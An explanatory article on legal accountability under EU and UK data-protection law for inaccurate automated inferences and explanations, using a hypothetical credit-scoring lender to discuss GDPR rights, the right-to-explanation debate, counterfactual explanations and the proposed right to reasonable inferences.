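# Legal accountability for inaccurate AI explanations and inferences

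## Machine inferences, explanations and the rules that govern them

Banks, employers and public offices use software to draw conclusions about people and decide what to do about them. Sometimes the software also writes the letter explaining the decision. Chatbots answer questions about named people. Any of these outputs can be wrong. Legal accountability concerns who must answer for the error, to whom, and under which rule.

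An inference is a conclusion or prediction about a person drawn from other data. A credit score is the standard example, but some inferences use less obvious data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), in which the lawyer Sandra Wachter and the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt summarise their longer paper, mentions lending decisions that draw on Facebook data and predictions of Parkinson's disease from how people use a search engine. In Europe, inferences are governed mainly by data-protection law, whose central text is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, in use since May 2018.

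### One applicant and four faults

Take an invented lender that scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 500 + 2 × (months at current address) − 45 × (missed payments on record)

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 540. An applicant has lived at her address for 30 months and has one missed payment on record, so she scores 500 + 60 − 45 = 515. She is 25 points short, and the lender's computer refuses her without any employee opening the file. Real credit models have many more terms, but the faults that matter in law already appear in a model this small.

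Suppose another customer with the same name missed the payment, and somebody attached it to her file by mistake. Her true score is 560, well above the cut-off. The formula worked as designed, but on a false fact. A wrong input like this is usually the easiest fault to prove, since a bank statement may settle it. It is also easy to correct, because she qualifies once the entry is deleted and the formula is run again.

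Now suppose that every entry in a file is true. The formula adds two points for each month at the same address, because someone at the lender believes, perhaps on good evidence, that people who move less often repay more reliably. An applicant who moved a year ago and has never missed a payment scores 524. The lender turns her down too, and her file has no errors to correct. She disputes the inference from time at an address to reliable repayment, which is questionable. The lender may be able to show that its scores are statistically accurate, meaning right about most people, and still be wrong about her. Such an error is hard to detect. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out in the Oxford Internet Institute summary that nobody can verify a prediction at the time of the decision. A lender that refuses a loan cannot verify its prediction later either, because it never sees whether the applicant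 would have repaid.

The lender then writes to the first applicant, citing low income as the reason for its decision. This explanation is false, because the formula has no term for income and she would still score 515 if her salary doubled. A faithful explanation would cite what produced the score, which was the missed payment and the length of time at her address. One short way to give it is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ in her data for the decision to differ. With no missed payment on record, she would have scored 560; with the missed payment, she would have needed 43 months at her address instead of 30. Both statements are true, and the one about the missed payment would have led her straight to the error in her file, whereas the letter about income gives her reason to seek a raise. A false explanation can also accompany a decision that is sound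 by the lender's own rules, as it would here if she really had missed that payment and 515 were the correct score.

The remaining fault can occur without a formula or a decision. Suppose a neighbour types the applicant's name into a chatbot and reads a confident but false statement that a court once declared her bankrupt. A chatbot composes its answers from statistical patterns in its training text, so there may be no entry about a bankruptcy in any file for her to find and have deleted. Nobody has refused her anything yet, either.

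### Whose data they are, and who answers for them

The GDPR covers only personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That person, here the applicant, is called the data subject and must be a living human, not a company. The missed payment and the 30 months are clearly personal data. The rule of two points a month is not personal data by itself, because it doesn't relate to any particular person. The score of 515 is harder to classify because it is about the applicant, but the lender created it rather than getting it from her or observing it. The drafters did consider such data, since Article 4 also defines "profiling" as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including her economic situation and reliability. How much protection a score gets is one of the main points in dispute.

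The controller is the organisation that decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data. The lender chose to score its applicants and how to do it, so it is the controller and is responsible for the processing. If the lender hires a firm to run the software on its instructions, that firm is a processor and has narrower duties.

Responsibility is harder to allocate in the chatbot case. The curious neighbour falls outside the regulation, which exempts purely personal or household activity. The company behind the chatbot cannot rely on that exemption because, under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for such activity. It would apply even if the company were based in California, because Article 3 covers organisations outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in the Union, whether or not those people pay.

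Everything above depends on the definition of personal data, which the European Commission proposed to narrow in November 2025. Under its amendment, data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily count as personal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' joint position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) reports that this position keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position at that point, and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until it does, so the 2016 wording remains in force for now.

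### What the GDPR requires

Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The duty is therefore one of reasonable effort, and whether data are inaccurate depends on what they are for. A stranger's missed payment is inaccurate on any reading when used to judge her credit. Her score of 515 is harder to assess because it is the correct result of the calculation, if the inputs are accepted, but may be badly wrong as a forecast that she will not repay. The article does not specify which of the two a judge should consider. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the lender needs to keep evidence of the steps it took.

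Articles 13 to 15 cover what she can find out. Under Article 13, a lender that collects data from her must inform her at the time. Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere, as a record of missed payments usually does. The lender then has at most a month to inform her, with some exceptions, and must also name the source. Article 15 gives her a right of access, so she can request confirmation that the lender holds data about her, a copy of them, and any available information about their source. This is the most useful of the three when an input is wrong, because she would see the missed payment in the copy and learn from the source information whom to pursue. For automated decisions, all three articles also require the lender to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences it expects for her.

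Once she has found the error, Article 16 entitles her to have it corrected without undue delay. She can also have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. Article 18 lets her require the lender to stop using the disputed entry for most purposes while it checks her claim. Article 19 requires the lender to pass the correction on to everyone who received the entry, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. These rights concern the record, and Article 16 has no wording about reopening the refusal that followed from it.

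She must rely on Article 22 to challenge the refusal itself. It protects her from decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, public guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the same three exceptions and describes processing as automated when no human intervenes. Article 22 would therefore not apply if a loan officer read the file and reached her own decision.

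A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still offer safeguards. These must at least let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view, and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 sets no standard for when the lender must reverse a contested decision. The employee who reviews the file may check the sum, find that 500 + 60 − 45 is 515, and refuse her again.

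Some of what people most often attribute to Article 22 is in Recital 71, one of the 173 numbered paragraphs before the GDPR's articles in which the lawmakers give their reasons. Judges use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital does not bind anyone and cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions Article 22 covers, so the applicant's case is of the right kind. Both the article and the recital list human intervention, a chance to be heard and a chance to challenge the decision as safeguards, but only the recital adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

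Under the recital, controllers should also use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling and minimise the risk of errors. This is the regulation's plainest wording on the quality of the statistics behind a score, and the applicant who moved house would most like to rely on it. But like the line about explanations, it appears in a recital, which is not legally binding on its own.

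Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from an infringement, financial or otherwise, can claim compensation from the controller or processor. If the false entry cost the applicant her loan and she borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, she has an obvious claim for the extra interest. The lender is not liable if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. Where several organisations are responsible, each owes her the whole sum, and they settle the shares among themselves afterwards. But the claim requires an infringement, so if using time at an address as a sign of reliability breaches no article, she can recover nothing under Article 82, however much it costs her.

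### Regulators and courts

Each member state must have at least one independent supervisory authority to enforce the GDPR. The applicant can complain free of charge to an authority in the country where she lives or works, or where the infringement took place. The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate", which gives it considerable discretion. If it tells her nothing about the progress or outcome within three months, she can take it to court. For a company that operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main establishment normally takes the lead.

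On paper, a regulator can demand information, enter premises, order a controller to correct or erase data, and ban the processing. Breaches of the accuracy principle or of a data subject's rights can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The applicant receives none of that money, and Article 58 does not empower the regulator to award her compensation, so she has to sue for it. She need not complain to the regulator first, and she can sue in her own country unless the controller is a public authority of another member state using its public powers.

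Her case would go to a national court. A judge who is unsure what a provision of EU law means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, and a court of last instance must ask when it needs the answer to decide the case. The European Parliament's *Preliminary reference procedure* describes this as a dialogue between courts. The procedure is meant to ensure that EU law has the same meaning everywhere in the Union, according to the Court of Justice's *Recommendations to national courts and tribunals* (2016). The Court might decide whether a prediction can be "inaccurate" within the meaning of Article 5, but it would not decide whether the applicant gets her loan. The national judge would then apply the Court's answer to her file.

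It is not entirely clear how far such an answer binds anyone else. According to the European Parliament, it strictly binds only the courts dealing with that case, although other national courts should take it into account. The law professor Morten Broberg describes this narrow view as one that some observers originally held. The difference seldom matters in practice, because the rulings carry about as much authority as those of a national supreme court. For example, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the 2025 judgment on what counts as "meaningful information", began when a mobile phone operator turned down a single customer (Arthur Cox, 2025), but companies across the EU now have to consider it.

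The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as a separate domestic law when it left the EU. The two texts diverged at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, and the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has since gained British amendments that have no force in the EU. These amendments include four new articles, 22A to 22D, which replace Article 22, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. To identify a rule, one therefore has to know whether an article number refers to the UK or the EU version.

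### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone defends the false entry in the first applicant's file, but people disagree much more about the case of the applicant who moved house. Wachter, Mittelstadt and their co-author Chris Russell argue that explaining such a decision to her is not enough. They think the law needs new duties, including a duty on the lender to justify a risky inference before using it and a duty on chatbot companies to take care that what their systems tell people is true. Other lawyers reply that the existing articles, properly read and enforced, already cover wrong inferences and false explanations, so she needs a willing court or regulator more than a new right. A third camp would regulate more lightly, letting the lender automate the decision as long as she can learn of it, contest it and have a person review it.

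## Does European law give a right to an explanation?

In the two years before the GDPR took effect, journalists, researchers and a committee of the House of Commons reported that it would entitle people to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman made the best-known version of the claim in a short 2016 paper for a technical audience. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the regulation contains no such right. The question matters to the applicant whose letter blamed her income, because if no rule entitles her to an explanation of her refusal, it is harder to say which rule the lender broke by sending her a false one.

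### The case against the right

An explanation can be about a system or a decision. A lender explains its system by describing which data it looks at, how it combines them and what it uses the score for. It explains a decision by telling the applicant that she scored 515 and that the missed payment lowered her score by 45 points. Before the lender has scored her, it can explain only the system, because it has not decided anything yet. Afterwards it can explain either. The popular claim was about a right to have a particular decision explained after it was made, and Wachter and colleagues looked for that right.

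Wachter and colleagues started with Article 22 of the GDPR, which lists safeguards but leaves out the explanation mentioned in Recital 71. They see no ambiguity in that list for the recital to resolve. They cite *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". They also think it would be unfair to fine a company for neglecting a duty that no article states.

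The drafting history supports them. The Commission's original proposal of 2012 had no right to an explanation. The European Parliament wanted to put one in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested moving it to a recital, and the final text follows the Council. The right was therefore probably left out of the binding article on purpose.

In a later version of their paper, Goodman and Flaxman relied on Articles 13 and 14, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues answer that both duties normally have to be met before there is any decision to explain.

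Article 15 is harder to reconcile with their argument, as they admit, because it sets no deadline, so the applicant can ask after the refusal. They argue that identical wording should have the same meaning in all three articles. The lender must also tell her about the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, an odd phrase for a decision it has already made. The German version has *angestrebten Auswirkungen*, or intended consequences, which sounds even more like a plan. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the "logic involved" is a separate item in the list, and a company could describe past logic and future consequences in one letter.

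They have better evidence from the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced and which already contained a right to know the logic of automated processing. National authorities had mostly treated it as a right to learn how a system works in general. French and British law let companies withhold the exact weight they gave each factor. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit bureau SCHUFA keep its scoring formula, weights and comparison groups secret, although the court also found that a human had made the decision. German law separately let people ask for the main reasons behind an automated refusal, a provision the legislature would probably not have needed if the right of access already covered those reasons. Austria was less consistent, and its data protection commission once said the right could extend to the criteria and their weights, subject to trade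 secrets.

This leaves the applicant with what Wachter and colleagues call a "right to be informed" that automated decision-making exists and how the system works. Even if a court went further, they expected the right to cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it might not apply if a loan officer had glanced at the file. Parliament had also tried and failed to extend Article 22 to "predominantly" automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues were also unsure whether the article bans solely automated decisions or merely lets people object to them. Eight member states had treated the directive's version as a ban, while in Britain people had to object. If applicants must object first, a lender can keep refusing people automatically until one of them notices and objects.

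Wachter and colleagues regard the lack of a right to an explanation as a critical gap, and the first of their eight recommendations is to add the right to Article 22. Their article is less blunt than its title, because they accept that courts might establish the right. A court could decide that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand, or it could find the right in Article 15, which Wachter and colleagues thought possible but unlikely. Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that the Court of Justice "arguably confirmed" the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

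### What makes information meaningful

In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, also from 2017, Selbst and Powles argue that the search for this right should have started with Articles 13 to 15, which plainly require "meaningful information" whatever Article 22 leaves out. The old directive required only "knowledge of the logic involved". Because lawmakers added the word "meaningful", they argue, a court has to give the word some effect.

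Under the practical test they propose, the information must make sense to the applicant, who is probably not a statistician, and let her act on it. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to use her rights, for example to contest the refusal or to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. The French and Dutch texts of the regulation support this reading, since both use a word for "useful" where the English has "meaningful". Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, likewise treat access to information as essential to exercising the other rights.

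The hypothetical lender would find this test hard to meet. It might write that it considers payment history and time at the current address. That description is true and could prompt the applicant to check both entries, but she could not tell from it whether the missed payment led to the refusal. She would also need the weights, or similar information about how much each factor affected the decision.

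Once she has the weights, however, explaining the system also explains the decision. This is Selbst and Powles's best argument. Most machine-learning models are deterministic after training, so the same input always gives the same output. Anyone who knows the lender's formula, its cut-off and the applicant's data can work out the 515 and see why it led to a refusal. The applicant could even do this before the lender does, so the objection about timing also fails. Wachter and colleagues partly concede the point, because they accept that full disclosure of a simple linear model allows people to predict particular decisions in advance.

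The lender's formula has two terms, but an applicant would learn nothing from a printout of a network with millions of weights, and the company would call it a trade secret. Selbst and Powles accept that many systems are hard to explain at either level. They reply that if the law requires an explanation that some technology cannot provide, companies may not use that technology for these decisions. They show that a company can hardly give a meaningful account of its system without helping the applicant understand her own case. They deliberately leave open how much detail a court should demand, because they fear that a rigid rule would block useful models.

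Selbst and Powles also point out an inconsistency in Wachter and colleagues' argument. Wachter and colleagues set Recital 71 aside because recitals are not binding, yet they rely on Recitals 47 and 63 to argue that trade secrets could sharply limit what a company must disclose. Selbst and Powles are less persuasive on the drafting history. They suggest that the negotiators may have left explanations out of Article 22 because Articles 13 to 15 already covered them. This is possible, but they offer no evidence that anyone in the negotiations thought so.

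Malgieri and Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, reach a similar result through the idea of legibility. An algorithm is legible when the people it affects can obtain information about it and understand that information. A company would have to explain both how it built the algorithm and how it uses it in practice. If a lender's staff treated scores just under the cut-off differently from the rest, the lender would have to explain that as well as the formula. Malgieri and Comandé also read "solely" in Article 22 less strictly, so that the article still covers a decision when a loan officer merely signs off the score. Without a reading like this, even a strong right to an explanation would apply to very few decisions.

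In *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), the American law professor Margot Kaminski reads the GDPR's articles together with its recitals and the official guidelines, because the law leaves much of its detail for regulators and companies to work out. On her reading, an applicant who has a right to contest a decision must also be able to learn enough about it to do so. Neither the recitals nor the guidelines bind a court, but a company that ignores the guidelines goes against the published views of the authorities that can fine it. The guidelines came from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board. As Oxford Law Blogs (2018) quotes them, a company should find simple ways to tell people "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision".

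The guidelines are weak support for such a right, though. The "or" in that sentence seems to let the lender choose between giving its reasons and listing its criteria. Selbst and Powles also found conflicting passages in the draft. In one, the regulators wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". In another, they described Article 15 as "a more general form of oversight" and distinguished it from a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, found scholars still divided over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a single decision.

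In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), the British legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that a right to an explanation would help people much. They think useful information about an algorithm is easier to produce than many lawyers suppose, but they worry about relying on individuals to use it. Privacy law already expects people to read notices, make requests and pursue complaints, and most have neither the time nor the expertise. A right to an explanation could add to that burden while creating the illusion of a remedy. Edwards and Veale would put more effort into impact assessments, judicial review and organisations that act on behalf of users, and they speak of moving towards a "right to better decisions".

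This objection holds even if Selbst and Powles are right about the text. The applicant with the false entry needs only a hint that she should check her file. Even a perfect explanation would leave the applicant who moved house, and everyone else who had moved recently, facing the same formula.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell assume that the law does not require an explanation of a particular decision, and ask what companies could offer anyway. They think a person may want an explanation to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, or to learn what to change to get a different result next time. None of these aims requires the person to know how the model works internally. In their example, a lender tells a refused applicant that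 his income was £30,000 and that he would have got the loan with £45,000.

They would give such statements to everyone, whether or not the decision was favourable and whether or not a human took part in it. This would avoid the restrictions in Article 22, and part of the appeal is that companies would not have to disclose their models.

To find a counterfactual, a computer looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would produce the desired score. The search has this form:

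minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, 30 months and one missed payment, and x′ is an altered version of that data. The model f, whose internal weights stay fixed during the search, gives the real data a score f(x) of 515. The target score y′ is 540. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and d(x, x′), the distance between the real and the altered data, penalizes changing too much. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts compared with a change. In practice the computer picks a value for λ, finds the best x′, and repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

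If only the months change, and each extra month counts as one twentieth of a unit of distance, the best compromise at λ = 0.001 is 36.25 months, which scores 527.5 and is still a refusal. It rises to about 41.9 months (a score of 538.75) at λ = 0.01 and about 42.4 months (539.9) at λ = 0.1. As λ increases, the result approaches 42.5 months, which scores exactly 540. In whole months she needs 43, which gives 500 + 86 − 45 = 541.

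The one twentieth comes from the way Wachter and colleagues measure distance. A month and a missed payment are not comparable units, so they divide each change by how much that feature usually varies between people:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

In this formula, xₖ is the applicant's real value for feature k, and x′ₖ is the altered one. MADₖ is the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between each person's value and the median value in the data. A few extreme cases barely affect it. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. In the example, the deviation is 20 for months at an address and 1 for missed payments.

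The choice of distance can change the explanation given for the same person and the same model. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would have led to an average prediction. For one black student with a low prediction, using a plain squared distance raised the grade average from 3.3 to 5.3, barely changed the exam score and changed the student's race. Using the distance above left the grade average at 3.3, raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and again changed the student's race.

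The search can also return impossible values. Race in these data was either 0 or 1, but an early version of the search proposed −0.3. The lender's search would similarly suggest that the applicant should have had 0.44 of a missed payment. Running the search once with the missed payment and once without it, then comparing the results, solves this problem.

### Two true explanations

The table below makes that comparison for the applicant who scored 515. The lender approves every score of 540 or more, so any of these counts as reaching the target. The last column shows what happens if the deviation for months is 10 instead of 20.

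| Change to her data | New score | Distance, if the deviation for months is 20 | Distance, if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 months at the address instead of 30 | 541 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| No missed payment | 560 | 1 | 1 |

Both statements are true. With a deviation of 20, the search returns the longer stay at the address. If the lender measured the deviation in a group of applicants whose address histories were more alike and got 10, the search would return the missed payment. Both figures are valid. If more than half of the lender's applicants have no missed payments, the deviation for that feature is zero and the formula divides by zero, so someone at the lender has to choose a scale by hand. Wachter and colleagues present their distance only as a sensible first choice, to be adapted to each case.

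Which reason the letter gives matters a great deal to the applicant, because the missed payment belongs to another customer. If the letter mentions the payment, she will dispute it and get her loan, but if it mentions the 43 months instead, she may wait 13 months for a loan she should have had at once. She could not call that letter inaccurate, since anyone who ran the formula would confirm it. An explanation of a larger model is harder to check.

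Wachter and colleagues recognize this difficulty and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. That would solve the problem here, because a letter could mention both of the model's features. With hundreds of features, the lender has to choose which ones to mention, and it is not a neutral party. If it would rather not reopen old files, it has a reason to prefer statements about time at an address. The GDPR has no specific rule about which true statement to choose.

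A counterfactual can also mislead by what it leaves out. In the experiment with law students, one network scored everyone, but the counterfactuals changed race only for black students. A white student who read only his own explanation would not have known that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding from such an explanation that it didn't, and they think large statistical comparisons are better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. Edwards and Veale take a similar view.

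The applicant who moved house a year ago has no missed payments and scored 524. Her counterfactual is that she would have scored 540 with 20 months at her address. This helps her decide when to apply again, provided the lender keeps the same formula for the next eight months. It gives her no grounds to contest the refusal, because it takes for granted the rule she objects to.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such statements describe what a decision-maker believes, which may be false. In a footnote, they give the example of someone who believes a person is more trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. A lender who applied that rule could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been born in early January.

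By 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the work on explanations, including their own, had a "common blind spot". The full-length version of *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* argues that people need a legal or ethical basis for demanding an explanation and for determining what it must contain. The researchers saw little reason to expect companies to volunteer a full account of why a decision was justified and how accurate it was.

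## The argument for a right to reasonable inferences

Suppose the lender sends an accurate and complete explanation to the applicant who moved house a year ago. It gives her score of 524, the cut-off of 540 and the two points the formula awards for each month at an address. She thinks the formula treats her unfairly, but to challenge the refusal she has to name a legal rule the lender broke, and she doesn't know of one.

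Wachter and Mittelstadt begin from this difficulty in their full-length 2019 article in the *Columbia Business Law Review*. They argue that an explanation helps a person only if there is a standard that the decision can violate. In their example, an employer may choose its staff much as it likes, but it may not reject someone for her ethnicity, so a rejected candidate who learns the reason can check it against discrimination law. She needs to see only enough of the employer's procedure to tell whether it followed that rule. Where no rule exists, they write, decision-makers will "never be in violation of the law", however fully they explain themselves. An applicant who learns why the lender refused her also still doesn't know whether it had good reason to.

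The article mostly argues that European data-protection law has no such standard for inferences. It relies on two Court of Justice judgments on the 1995 directive, which defined personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

### An asylum file and an exam script

A Dutch case officer who proposes a decision on a residence permit explains the proposal to a reviser in an internal document called the minute. The minute records the applicant's name, nationality, religion and statements. It also contains a legal analysis, which can run from a few sentences to several pages and may discuss whether the applicant is believable. Until July 2009 the immigration minister released minutes on request. The minister then began giving applicants only a summary of their data, because there were too many requests, applicants often misunderstood the analysis, and officers had begun to record less of their discussions.

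Three of them went to court for the full document, and their cases led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2014), usually known as *YS and M and S*. YS had been refused a permit, while M and S had received permits without being told why. The document might have shown M why the ministry did not consider M a refugee. The European Commission and three governments argued that an analysis of a person's situation is that person's personal data. Three other governments, including the Dutch, disagreed, and the Court sided with them. It held that the applicant's name, nationality and religion are personal data but the legal analysis is not. At most, the analysis is information about how the authority assessed the case and applied the law to it.

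Wachter and Mittelstadt focus most on the Court's reasoning. A person has a right of access so that she can check her data, and the Court did not think a legal analysis was "liable to be the subject of a check of its accuracy" by the applicant. Giving her access to the analysis would serve government transparency, which was not the directive's purpose. The Court had made the same distinction in *Bavarian Lager* in 2010, a case about the rules for the EU's own institutions.

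The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, used a person's weight to illustrate the distinction. Stating the weight in kilos and calling the person obese may both express a fact about him, but the reasoning that leads from the kilos to "obese" is not a fact about him. In the lender's file, the 12 months at an address correspond to the kilos, and "poor credit risk" might correspond to "obese". The applicant objects to the reasoning that leads from the 12 months to "poor credit risk".

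In the other case, Peter Nowak had repeatedly failed an accountancy exam and asked Ireland's Institute of Chartered Accountants for all the personal data it held about him, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-434/16, Nowak*. The institute sent him 17 items but withheld his exam script. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that his answers and the examiner's comments, but not the exam questions, were his personal data, and that he had in principle a right to access that data. Opinions and assessments count as personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

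This may help people with bad credit scores less than it seems to, because Wachter and Mittelstadt found that Nowak had only limited grounds for challenging the data once he had them. He could not correct his wrong answers, since the exam was meant to test what he knew on the day. He could object that someone had mixed up his script with another candidate's, that pages had gone missing, or that the comments did not record what the examiner really thought. If he believed the examiner had been too harsh, he had to use the exam's own appeal procedure. The Advocate General in his case wrote that the comments "would not be wrong or in need of correction" even if the evaluation behind them was unjustified.

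The first applicant's file contains another customer's missed payment, which is very like a mixed-up exam script, so she can have the file corrected. The applicant who moved house is like a candidate who thinks her mark is too low.

This reading has two weaknesses. First, the Court says in *Nowak* that both the answers and the comments "may be subject to rectification or erasure". Wachter and Mittelstadt quote the sentence in a footnote and call it "inconceivable" that the Court meant to let candidates rectify the examiner's opinion. The Court's examples support them, but the sentence can be read more broadly. Second, other lawyers hold that an opinion can already count as inaccurate under the law.

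The other weak point is that YS and Nowak both had another way to appeal, YS to an immigration court and Nowak to an exam board. Wachter and Mittelstadt agree that it would be odd for a data-protection authority to re-mark exams. Someone refused a private loan often has no comparable procedure, so a later court might decline to extend the two judgments to lenders. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that this could happen, because the Court interprets each right in light of what the data are for. But they think it unlikely in credit cases, because a person who applies for a loan is asking the lender to assess her, and a right to rewrite the assessment would defeat that purpose.

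### "Economy class" data

Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that the law gives people some control over the data used to evaluate them but very little over the evaluation itself. They call inferences "economy class" personal data and support the label by examining the GDPR's rights one at a time.

The right to know has a gap for data that a company infers itself. Article 13 requires a company to inform people when it collects their data, before it has inferred anything, and Article 14 covers only data obtained from elsewhere. A lender that buys a score from a credit bureau must therefore tell the applicant what category of data it has received, but a lender that calculates the score itself has no such duty. It must still give her information about the logic involved in a fully automated refusal, so the gap matters most when a company infers something without making such a decision. For example,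 a shop may infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant and use this only to choose her advertisements. She can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 if she suspects that the inference exists and knows whom to ask, but the shop may reply that its trade secrets limit what it must hand over.

Correction under Article 16 works best when someone can prove what is true. A person can show that her recorded income or marital status is wrong, but it is much harder to disprove the label "high-risk borrower" or a prediction that she will apply for a mortgage within two years. The national regulators of the Article 29 Working Party took a broader view than the Court in their non-binding guidelines, and thought people could correct the score as well as the data behind it. A patient whose medical profile predicted heart disease could at least add a statement of his own.

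Article 21 allows people to object to processing, but only if the company justifies the processing by a public task or by its own "legitimate interests". The article does not apply to a lender that relies on the loan contract instead. Objections to direct marketing always succeed, but any other objection fails if the company has "compelling legitimate grounds" to continue, a phrase the GDPR does not define.

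A person can request deletion under Article 17 after a successful objection, or after withdrawing consent if the company has no other legal basis for processing the data. Some commentators argue that the money a company spent on producing an inference should outweigh a request to delete it. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that almost any business could make this argument, which would leave the right an "empty shell". Deletion would also do little for the applicant, because the lender would calculate the same score of 524 if she applied again the next day.

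That leaves her right under Article 22 to contest an automated decision. According to the argument, she can win if the lender used a false or incomplete entry, had no lawful basis for using her data, or broke some other law, such as a ban on discrimination. Otherwise the lender can confirm its refusal.

Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt that the GDPR's general principles supply the missing standard. Article 5 requires processing to be fair and data to be accurate and relevant. But they follow a reading of "fair" as requiring openness towards the person, and they think accuracy and relevance apply only to input data. The European Data Protection Board has linked fairness to what people can reasonably expect. Wachter and Mittelstadt answer that a practice can become normal without becoming justified, so a lender should not gain a defence merely because every other lender does the same.

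### Which inferences the right would cover

Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore propose a new right to reasonable inferences. They want the Court of Justice to accept that data-protection law also concerns whether evaluations are accurate and fair, and they want lawmakers to add binding duties. The right would cover only "high-risk" inferences from large-scale data analysis. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to do so in future. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it for an important decision.

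The article is inconsistent about whether both conditions are required or one is enough. In one passage Wachter and Mittelstadt join the conditions with "and", as they did in their 2018 summary on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog. Three pages later they use "or" and explain that either condition should suffice because requiring both might set the threshold too high, though they leave the question open to debate. The choice makes a large difference, as three examples show.

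| Inference and its use | Invades privacy or harms reputation? | Hard to verify and used for an important decision? | Covered if either is enough | Covered only if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop infers pregnancy from purchases and uses it only for advertising | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The lender predicts poor repayment from 12 months at an address and tells nobody else | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
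| An insurer infers a risk of depression from social media posts and refuses cover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If both conditions had to be met, the right would probably not protect the applicant who moved house. How long she has lived somewhere is hardly an intimate fact, and a score that never leaves the lender's computer does not affect what anyone else thinks of her. The version with "or", which requires only one condition, suits their argument better because they set out to help people facing inferences that nobody can prove right or wrong when the decision is made.

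An "important" decision is one with legal or similarly significant effects, the same test as in Article 22. Unlike Article 22, the new right would also cover decisions that are not fully automated, so a lender could not avoid it by having a loan officer glance at each file.

### What a company would have to justify

Before using such an inference widely, the company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable. Wachter and Mittelstadt use the phrase "normatively acceptable", meaning that using the data is right, not just useful. The debts of an applicant's Facebook friends might predict her own repayments fairly well, but many people would still say that a bank should not look at those debts.

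The hypothetical lender could easily show that its score is relevant, because a lender wants to know whether someone will repay. Using the same score to choose between job candidates would be harder to justify.

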